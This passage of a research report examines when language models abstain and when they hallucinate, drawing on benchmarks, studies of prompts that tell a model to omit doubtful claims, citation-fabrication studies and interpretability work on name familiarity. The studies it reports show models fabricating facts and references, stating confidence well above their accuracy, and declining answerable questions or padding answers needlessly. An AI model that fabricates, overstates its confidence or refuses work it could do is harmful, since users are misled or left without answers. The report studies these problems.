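The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words, including "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points, so having a third option mattered much more than which word was used. In one reply, a model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

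Many of the abstentions were unnecessary. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% of them right. Random guessing would get 50%, so this result is consistent with the models solving about a third of these questions and guessing on the rest. The researchers also used a separate program to read the models' written reasoning, which had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown".

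Ling and colleagues argue that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty, but their figures support a more mixed conclusion. The models' accuracy was 66% on the problems they declined and 79.4% on all the problems, so they tended to decline the harder ones. Across both sets, when the models could abstain, the share of wrong answers fell from about 21% to 6%, and accuracy on the problems they still answered rose from 79% to about 91%. Reliability improved much more than it did for the nine open models on obscure facts, but the models also gave about a quarter fewer right answers.

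The option may also have changed the meaning of the task. In logic, "unknown" can be the correct answer when a conclusion neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, and both sets contain other problems with that answer. An answer of "Unknown" could therefore have meant that the premises were insufficient, not that the model couldn't work out the answer. When the researchers asked for a reason, the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the problem being unanswerable. The problems were answerable, but the models' explanation is consistent with this reading.

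Adding an "Unknown" option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are closer to short factual ones. Accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points on any of the four sets, and the models chose "Unknown" between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, probably more because of the warning in the prompt than the extra option, although the models and questions also differed.

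### Abstention on medical questions

False details carry more risk in medicine. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) cites Omar and colleagues (2025) as evidence that adversarial prompts can trigger hallucinated clinical content. The paper's own benchmark, MedAbstain, tests more narrowly whether models abstain on medical multiple-choice questions when a key fact is missing.

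The researchers prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with essential details removed by GPT-4.1 mini, and one with both changes. They measured how often each model abstained and how uncertain it was. To measure uncertainty, they used the model's token probabilities to list the plausible options for each question, with the list designed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A longer list means more uncertainty.

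Adding the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than removing essential details did. This is worrying for a medical tool, since a missing detail is a better reason for doubt than an extra answer option. The measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the list of plausible options can grow just by including the new one. There were exceptions, including GPT-4.1, whose uncertainty didn't always rise.

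When models had the option to abstain, they generally used it most on questions with missing details. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and showing the model several worked examples or asking it to reason step by step made little difference. A model needs an explicit way to abstain, but offering one will also make it less certain about questions that contain all the necessary facts.

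### Recent models under the same instruction

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models on 6,000 difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models have no documents or search tools. The prompt instructs every model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

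A separate model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Two measures combine these marks:

**Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions**

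**hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)**

The hallucination rate is the percentage of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions, to which it gave a wrong answer. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), a Latvian news report from April, gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. Its index was therefore 57 − 37, or 20, which matches the score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from the same period. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and an index of 26.

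A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard covers models released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, which has an index of 43 and the highest accuracy, 67%. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best index, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

The table gives approximate results for seven models, partly calculated from these published scores with the formulas above. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The second-to-last column leaves out partially correct answers.

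| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Accuracy of the answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 70% | 36% |
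| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% | 73% |

The progress since 2025 comes largely from better knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7, but it answered many more correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 73% of the time, despite the instruction to answer only if confident. Fable 5.1 is therefore likely to give false answers to questions outside its knowledge, although there are fewer such questions than with an older model.

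A model with a lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily give more reliable answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much lower rate than GPT-5, but 42% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. It produced fewer than half as many false answers because it declined most of the questions. On the later leaderboard, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size is unlikely to know the answers to many expert questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth in November 2025.

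These results don't show how much the instruction contributes, because every model received it. Measuring that would require a second run without the instruction, as in the experiment on nine open models. The results also don't show whether each model mainly declined questions it would have got wrong. Had Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions it declined, it might have got almost all of them wrong, or it might have got many right. The differences between models probably reflect how their developers trained them to abstain at least as much as how well they follow the instruction.

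JurisTech's *2026 LLM Hallucination Benchmark Research Note* (2026) compared eight 2026 models on lending tasks under a neutral prompt and a "truthful" one. The models had to notice, for example, when bank statements didn't support a borrower's claimed profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the grade "Very Good" under both prompts, while GPT-5.5 dropped from "Very Good" to "Good" under the truthful one. A change of one grade could reflect either more fabrication or more needless caution. JurisTech sells software to lenders and tested the models itself.

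## Instructions to leave uncertain claims out of a long answer

A long answer can be partly right, so a model told to include only what it is sure of has to judge each claim, not just decide whether to answer the question. Tests on models from 2025 suggest that a sentence in the prompt is a poor way to get them to do this. With two open models, asking for at least 90% confidence instead of 10% did not consistently reduce the share of false claims. A slower method, in which the model scores each claim after writing and makes the doubtful ones vaguer, left fewer errors for the same amount of information. However, judges usually preferred GPT-5.2's original answers to the revised ones.

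### Several claims in one sentence

The sentence "Edda Varnholt, born in Lübeck in 1911, studied at Göttingen" makes three claims. In the earlier example, the model's confidence in them was 80%, 60% and 70%. Dropping the whole sentence to remove the false claim would also remove the two true ones.

To leave out an uncertain year, a model must detect the uncertainty before it writes the year, then finish the sentence another way. A model that reasons before answering can draft the text first, but it still has to judge each claim separately. Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Think Through Uncertainty* that existing methods for training models to estimate their confidence usually produce one score for the whole response, which can't identify the uncertain claims in it.

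Removing a few words can sometimes make a false claim true. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which claimed in February 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures dated from nearly two decades earlier, but the telescope has taken some, so the claim would have been true without "very first".

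### Three prompts

Goren and colleagues released their study in February 2026 and later revised it. They tested GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, all of which reason before answering. The models wrote 183 biographies and answered 76 questions on other subjects, such as astronomy and computer science. A fact-checking program then searched Wikipedia for evidence on each claim. The researchers define risk as the share of claims without support, which is 100% minus factual precision.

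They tried three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Main wording | When the model applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the detail to the uncertainty | "Answer the question at a level of granularity that fits your uncertainty." | While writing |
| Include only what passes a percentage | "Only include information that you are at least {theta}% confident about." | While writing |
| Revise your own answer | Remove or rewrite "any part of the answer that you are not confident about" | After writing |

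The researchers set the percentage, {theta}, to 10, 50 or 90, and also added a percentage to the revision prompt. They ran these versions on 36 biographies with the two gpt-oss models, and the results for the three percentages clustered together. Raising the number did not consistently lower the risk or reduce the amount of information. The researchers plotted the results without giving the values, so the size of any small effect is unclear.

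Both models could identify weak claims to a useful degree. When they scored their claims one by one and a program removed those below a threshold, raising the threshold reduced errors but also removed some information. A complete inability to identify weak claims therefore does not explain why the percentage in the prompt failed. Moon found a similar problem with short answers, where small open models abstained about as often at a 90% threshold as at 50%.

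The wording may have contributed too. The percentage prompt still included the sentence about matching detail to uncertainty. The revision prompt told the model to change any claim if its confidence was below the percentage, and any claim it was uncertain about. If the percentage is 10 and the model is 40% sure of a birth year, it should keep the year under the first rule but probably remove it under the second. A prompt with only the percentage might work better. Goren and colleagues also didn't try percentages on GPT-5.2, which may follow them more closely than the gpt-oss models.

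### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

The alternative that Goren and colleagues propose, selective abstraction, spreads the work over several prompts to the same model:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer.
2. In a new session, it splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. It reads the full list and gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100, with a short reason before each score.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions. Each version must be true if the one before it is true. The model then scores these versions too.
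5. A program picks the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. The model turns the selected claims back into continuous text, without adding anything.

The table applies these steps to the Varnholt biography with a threshold of 75%. The confidence values for the vaguer versions are invented for the example.

| Original claim | Confidence | Vaguer versions | Result |
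|---|---|---|---|
| She was a geologist | 95% | Not needed | Unchanged |
| She mapped the peat bogs of Jutland | 90% | Not needed | Unchanged |
| She was born in Lübeck | 80% | Not needed | Unchanged |
| She studied at Göttingen | 70% | She studied in Germany (90%) | She studied in Germany |
| She was born in 1911 | 60% | She was born in the 1910s (85%) | She was born in the 1910s |
| She won a royal medal in 1952 | 30% | She won a medal (40%); she received an award (50%) | Dropped |

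The final answer might read: "Edda Varnholt was a geologist, born in Lübeck in the 1910s. She studied in Germany and mapped the peat bogs of Jutland." All five claims are true. Replacing Göttingen with Germany made a false claim true, because Varnholt studied at Kiel, which is also in Germany. Deleting every claim below 75% would have left only three. The claim about the medal had to be deleted, because she never won a prize and no vaguer version could be both true and informative.

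The models could usually write such a series. Goren and colleagues inspected 582 steps from 150 series and judged 96.2% valid, meaning that the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

### How much information a vaguer claim keeps

To compare vaguer wording with deletion, the researchers needed to measure the information in a claim. They estimate how far the claim narrows down the possibilities. "Alan Turing was born in London" narrows the set of all people to those born in London. The smaller the remaining set, the more informative the claim:

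**information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of entities of that type)**

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England.

| Claim | People who fit | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 |
| Was born in England | 135,340 | 1 − log(135,340)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.28 |
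| Was born in London | 20,313 | 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39 |

Changing "London" to "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. In this study, coverage is the total information in the edited answer divided by the total in the original.

Vaguer wording beat deletion mainly because it loses less coverage per claim, so a developer can set a higher threshold and reword more doubtful claims before the answer becomes as thin as one edited by deletion. Goren and colleagues varied the threshold for both methods, plotted risk against coverage, and compared the areas under the two curves. The area for vaguer wording was smaller, and therefore better, for all five models on both sets of questions. It was 20.68% smaller on average for biographies and 13.24% smaller for other subjects. The largest difference was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's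 biographies.

Part of this advantage comes from counting more true claims rather than removing more false ones. Suppose an answer has ten claims, four of them false, and the model detects two of the false ones. Deleting those two leaves two false claims out of eight, a risk of 25%. Replacing them with true but vaguer claims also leaves two false claims, but out of ten, a risk of 20%.

The same idea has worked on short questions. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrote uncertain answers as more general ones on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, and accuracy improved as the answers became less specific.

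### How the plain prompts compared

Each plain prompt produces one answer instead of a range, so Goren and colleagues compared its result with selective abstraction at the same coverage. The table shows how many percentage points higher the risk was with the plain prompt.

| Model | Match detail, biographies | Match detail, other subjects | Revise once, biographies | Revise once, other subjects |
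|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.14 | 1.69 | 11.01 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.59 | 10.41 | 10.72 | 3.92 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.38 | 11.32 | 12.19 | −1.93 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.42 | 4.79 | 14.36 | 4.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.58 | 19.86 | 7.44 | 15.92 |
| Average | 12.02 | 9.61 | 11.15 | 4.47 |

If selective abstraction left 20% of the claims in a set of biographies unsupported, the prompt telling the model to match detail to uncertainty would typically leave about 32% unsupported for the same amount of information. Self-revision did better than selective abstraction in one case, gpt-oss-20b on other subjects, where its risk was 1.93 points lower.

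On other subjects, GPT-5.2's self-revision and selective abstraction also differed by only 0.04 points. This could mean that a strong model can revise such answers well with one plain instruction. But the gap would also be close to zero if the model had changed almost nothing, since both methods start from an ordinary answer. The comparison doesn't include how much information the revised answers kept, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

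The gaps also don't measure how much a plain prompt improves on no instruction, since a prompt could reduce errors substantially and still be 12 points behind. Goren and colleagues report that the plain prompts' results were generally closer to those of deleting low-confidence claims than to those of selective abstraction, and that some prompts did worse than deletion.

In another test, the researchers kept the splitting and scoring but had the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely instead of writing an ordered series of vaguer versions. The ordered series beat free rewriting by only 7.13% in area under the curve on biographies and 8.28% on other subjects. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, free rewriting was ahead by 0.36%, well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model consider one claim at a time.

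### Why a model struggles to revise its own answer

Revising an answer lets a model use the full draft to select which claims to keep, but it doesn't give the model any new facts. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes this limit for chain-of-verification, a method in which the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them itself and then revises. A model that has learned a false birthplace may repeat it when answering those questions.

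Chain-of-verification did worse than a single revision in Goren and colleagues' comparison. At equal coverage, its risk was 15.56 points higher than selective abstraction's on biographies and 20.59 points higher on other subjects. When five answers were sampled and their common content merged, the risk was 16.17 and 26.07 points higher than selective abstraction's, respectively.

Repeating the revision prompt didn't help either. The average gaps grew to 20.18 and 17.70 points after two rounds, and were 19.47 and 18.45 after four. The gap could widen even if the second revision added no errors. If it removed true and false claims in similar proportions, the answer would lose information without becoming more accurate, while selective abstraction would have a lower risk at that reduced coverage.

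Revision can also damage good answers on other tasks. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested revision in 29 open models without giving them new evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points, but it also turned 19.1% of its initially correct answers into wrong ones. On BoolQ, the wording of the revision prompt changed the balance between errors fixed and errors introduced.

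*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks where the model can easily check the result, such as those with explicit constraints. A model can see that a draft broke a word limit by rereading it, but it can't find Varnholt's university by rereading her biography. The study didn't test long-form writing, so it only indirectly supports this explanation of Goren and colleagues' results.

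### Dependence on the model's own confidence

Selective abstraction can correct a false claim only if the model gives it a low score. Goren and colleagues compared ways of scoring the claims in biographies written by gpt-oss-120b. They evaluated each method by its AUROC, the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, the best measure based on token probabilities had 0.69, and P(True) had 0.35, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

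This ranking conflicts with that of Kumaran and colleagues, who found token probabilities more informative than stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. Differences in method might explain the conflict. Goren and colleagues had the model give a reason before each score, and they measured token probabilities on the rewritten claims, not on the original answer. Vaguer wording still beat deletion by 26.8% when they used token probabilities for both.

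An AUROC of 0.74 is far from perfect, and other models may do worse. Before training their model to estimate its confidence, Liu and Wang report AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.59 on two sets of general questions and 0.69 on biographies. At 0.54, a confidence threshold would remove true claims almost as readily as false ones.

The scores were also much too high. In a small test on ten biographies, Goren and colleagues measured risk and how long it took to produce an answer. Selective abstraction started from answers written with low reasoning effort.

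| Method | Risk, gpt-oss-120b | Seconds | Risk, gpt-oss-20b | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, low reasoning effort | 80.92% | 109.3 | 91.82% | 8.5 |
| Ordinary answer, high reasoning effort | 79.28% | 231.1 | 80.11% | 88.5 |
| Selective abstraction, threshold 50 | 70.92% | 281.2 | 75.00% | 79.8 |
| Selective abstraction, threshold 80 | 64.18% | 281.2 | 63.91% | 79.8 |

At a threshold of 80, the model had rated its confidence in every remaining claim above 80%, but the checker found support for only about 36% of those claims. A user who takes "at least 80% sure" to mean 80% accuracy would be badly misled. At this threshold, gpt-oss-120b kept 75.8% of the original information and gpt-oss-20b kept 35.9%.

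Developers can correct for overconfidence by using tests to choose the threshold. For each claim in a set of sample answers, Goren and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which the procedure produced a true version. For a target risk of 10%, they chose a threshold high enough for about 90% of those claims. When they calibrated on 30% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the average risk came close to the target. Thresholds calibrated on other subjects gave a less favourable trade-off on biographies. Ordinary users have no fact-checked answers to calibrate on, and typing a higher number into the prompt is not a substitute, since the gpt-oss models barely responded to it.

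### When caution turns into padding

gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor shows the effect of raising the threshold. Cukor was born in New York City in July 1899 and died in January 1983.

| Threshold | Birth | Death | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 August 1899, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, aged 94 | 69.77% | 100% |
| 75 | 1890s, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, aged 94 | 38.24% | 68.16% |
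| 98 | 1890s | No date | 16.67% | 17.92% |

A threshold of 75 corrected the birth date by making it vaguer, but let through the false birthplace and the false date of death. A threshold of 98 removed both, but replaced a fabrication with the padding sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

To test whether the edited answers were still useful, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 of them with the originals. They ran each comparison three times without labeling which answer was edited, and used the majority verdict. The edited answers won 58 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 21. One person also judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

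The result was different for GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, whose original answers won 12 comparisons against the edited ones, lost 3 and tied 5. In many of the comparisons that the edited answers lost, both versions seemed equally accurate, so the vaguer wording had only removed detail. Twenty pairs are a small sample, but the result is plausible because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix, and each unnecessary edit still removes information. The same procedure could therefore improve a weak model's answers but make a strong model's answers less useful.

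### Limits of the measurements

The researchers counted a claim as wrong if Wikipedia contradicted it or if the checker found no support there. In 500 cases they labelled by hand, 92.2% of the claims the checker marked as supported did have support in Wikipedia, and the checker recognised 90.5% of the claims that had support. These figures don't show how many true claims Wikipedia leaves out. A vague claim is also easier to support than a precise one, so some of the improvement may come from replacing true details that Wikipedia doesn't mention with vaguer claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the source of evidence affected factuality scores more than any of the five training methods it compared.

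Coverage has a different weakness, because it counts false information as well as true. A made-up claim about a medal from 1952 applies to very few people, so it counts as highly informative, and removing it lowers coverage. The Cukor biography kept only 17.92% of its information at the highest threshold, but much of the information removed was false.

The measure also gives more credit for rarer facts, even when they are less important. An exact date of birth scores higher than an occupation because fewer people share it, although most readers would rather know that Varnholt was a geologist. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how many of the important ones appear in the answer. This would penalise a biography for leaving out the subject's profession, even if it gave an exact date of birth.

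Selective abstraction also takes a lot of work. The average biography in the study contained 50.2 claims, with 4.5 vaguer versions of each, so if every claim fell below the threshold, there would be about 226 alternatives to write and score. gpt-oss-120b took more than two and a half times as long as for an ordinary answer, even with the claims processed in parallel. Reassembling the text was less of a problem, as the judges found that 95.56% of the selected claims in 500 reassembled answers were fully preserved and 0.19% were distorted.

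### Where a plain instruction has worked

Plain instructions have succeeded most clearly on tasks where the model can decline the whole item. In Hintsanen's 50-item test, the instruction eliminated GPT-4o's hallucinated answers and worked better than a separate gate that could block the model's output. With the gate, 18% to 24% of answers were still hallucinated across the three models tested. However, the gate never blocked an answerable question, while the instruction led to some answerable questions being declined. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo still made errors, mostly when the supplied documents conflicted.

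Those results don't readily apply to a biography written from memory, where the model must make dozens of decisions instead of one and has no document to check for gaps. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) tested instructions that state a factuality target for longer text. At the strictest setting, the instruction alone never produced an answer containing only verified facts, while a fine-tuned version of the model produced one 23.6% of the time.

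There is less evidence on current models. Goren and colleagues gave the plain prompts to no model newer than GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only to check the measurements, so their study doesn't show whether either model would leave out its own doubtful claims when told to.

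## Well-known and obscure topics

Language models generally have less information about obscure subjects than famous ones, because obscure subjects appear less in their training text. In a 2025 test, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression and nearly 30% of those on two less-studied disorders. Models also have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, which can lead them to decline questions about unfamiliar people. This signal can mislead when the name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. An instruction to leave out doubtful claims could help most with these subjects, but no study described here has tested it at different levels of fame.

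### Why models learn rare facts poorly

In pretraining, each passage of text shifts the model's weights slightly, making the words in that passage more probable. Thousands of texts state in many phrasings that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, and their effects add up. If a single web page says that Edda Varnholt, the fictional geologist, was born in Lübeck, it makes that answer only slightly more probable. The model also learns from many other texts which towns German scientists tend to come from. When a user asks where Varnholt was born, the model may name a likely German town, and the answer reads just like a fact it has learned well.

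The most direct measure of a fact's obscurity would be how often it appears in a model's training text. That text is private for most commercial models, so researchers use substitutes such as page views.

PopQA, the question set on which Moon's conversion of confidence into probability failed, uses Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a topic is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it because popular subjects often dominated existing question sets. Its developers drew random facts of 16 kinds from Wikidata and used handwritten templates to turn them into questions. Each of the roughly 14,000 questions comes with the number of page views for its subject and for its answer. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked the questions by the average of the two numbers, so a famous answer can raise the rank of a question about an obscure subject. If Varnholt's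 page had 100 views and Lübeck's had 50,000, the question about her birthplace would rank about level with one whose subject and answer each had 25,000.

A simpler measure is whether a subject has a Wikipedia page. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,919 subjects from real conversations between users and chatbots and had 15 models write about each one. Half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, and the models consistently hallucinated more on these subjects. The researchers checked the answers against material from web searches, which may also lack some true claims about subjects with little coverage.

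### Newer models

The link between popularity and accuracy is less uniform in newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about a subject, divided a random set of subjects into three tiers, and sampled 200 from each. It reports factual precision and recall (the share of the reference facts that the model supplies). The last column below, calculated from these two figures, is only a rough guide to how much each model wrote because it assumes that each correct claim matches one reference fact.

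| Model | Popularity | Precision | Recall | Claims per 100 reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 69% | 34% | 49 |
| | Middle | 64% | 34% | 53 |
| | High | 62% | 47% | 76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Low | 37% | 35% | 95 |
| | Middle | 43% | 37% | 86 |
| | High | 48% | 47% | 98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Low | 46% | 9% | 20 |
| | Middle | 43% | 9% | 21 |
| | High | 43% | 9% | 20 |

DeepSeek V3.2 has higher precision on more popular subjects, as expected. GPT-5.4 has lower precision on them, possibly because it makes fewer claims about obscure subjects. Based on the last column, it seems to make about half as many claims as there are reference facts for the least popular subjects, and about three-quarters as many for the most popular. By the same calculation, its false claims rise from about 15 to 29 per 100 reference facts. DeepSeek V3.2 makes nearly as many claims about obscure subjects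 as about popular ones, and more of its claims about obscure subjects are false.

GPT-5.4 therefore seems to limit itself on obscure subjects, as an instruction to omit doubtful claims would require. Such an instruction may help DeepSeek V3.2 more, but only if the model can identify which claims to omit. *Beyond Questions* varied the subjects in this experiment but not the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction would change either model's answers.

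### Invented references in mental health research

References are a useful test of fabrication because a researcher can look each one up. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) compared three mental disorders that differ in public awareness and amount of research in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. Major depressive disorder is the best known, followed by binge eating disorder. Body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied.

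In June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each disorder, each in a new conversation. One was a general overview of the disorder and its treatment, and the other covered the evidence for digital treatments. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the past ten years. The researchers then searched Google Scholar and other databases for every reference, and finally checked the journal issue where it should have appeared. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication, even if other details were wrong. The table shows the share of references that GPT-4o invented.

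| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

GPT-4o invented a much smaller share of references on depression than on binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.001). Narrowing the prompt from a general overview to digital treatments had no consistent effect. The share of invented references rose sharply for binge eating disorder but fell for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference between the two kinds of review was not statistically significant.

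Each figure in the middle two columns comes from a single review. References in the same review are not independent, because the model writes each one after seeing the earlier ones, so the statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. Repeating the prompts might change the 46% figure considerably.

None of the prompts told GPT-4o to leave out references it was unsure of, so the study doesn't measure the effect of such an instruction. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The request for at least 20 references may have encouraged invention. GPT-4o met that quota in its review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, where 11 of the 24 references were invented. Its review for body dysmorphic disorder had the same number of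 real references, 13, but stopped at 17 in total, so only four were invented. These are just two reviews, but researchers could test the effect of the quota by varying it and keeping the topic the same.

Many of the invented references would pass a quick check. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of them, and 21 of those led to a real article on an unrelated subject. The real references often contained errors too. Only 10 of the 34 real references for body dysmorphic disorder (29%) were fully correct, compared with 41 of 64 (64%) for depression. The paper's abstract gives the figure for body dysmorphic disorder as 20 of 34.

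Earlier versions of ChatGPT often invented references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* combined six studies, most of them on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and found that 51% of 732 references had no real source. Newer chatbots still invent references in specialised fields. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of neurocritical care, a GPT model invented 27% of its references and a Grok model 50%. Those rates come from one specialty, so they don't show how much its obscurity contributed.

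### How a model registers a familiar name

A model that can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones could use that ability to decline to answer instead of inventing something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability inside three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

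The researchers first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known to a model if it got at least two facts about the name right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the remaining names. They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on unknown names and on known ones. A feature active on 90% of the unknown names and 5% of the known ones would score 0.85.

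Some features separated known names from unknown ones well across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". To check the result on names the models were unlikely to know, the researchers tested the titles of 283 songs released after the training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these, as expected.

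To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the feature for unknown names, the model declined almost every question. When they blocked that feature, it declined far fewer. Boosting the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause a fabrication. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer with the boost. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The boosts were also very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

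The researchers found the features in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that pretraining produces the familiarity signal and post-training connects it to refusing. A prompt instruction can use that connection, but it can't supply a familiarity signal that the model lacks.

In March 2025, researchers described a fuller version of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In their account, declining is the default, and familiarity switches it off:

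1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen this push.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. If the suppression is strong enough, the model answers.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "known answer" features were active and the model replied "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, those features stayed inactive and the model apologised. Boosting them made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess in some runs. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

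Other experiments fit the account less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be far stronger than normal activity to have a visible effect. The four steps therefore describe only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

### Familiar names with little behind them

This mechanism responds to the name in a question, so a well-known name can prompt an answer even when the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model answered that it could not name one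 with confidence.

Several "known answer" features were active when the model was asked about Karpathy, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with the name therefore seems to have switched off the default refusal, and the model then produced a plausible guess. If so, a model should be most likely to fabricate details about people whose names it has often seen but whose dates, publications or prizes it has not learned.

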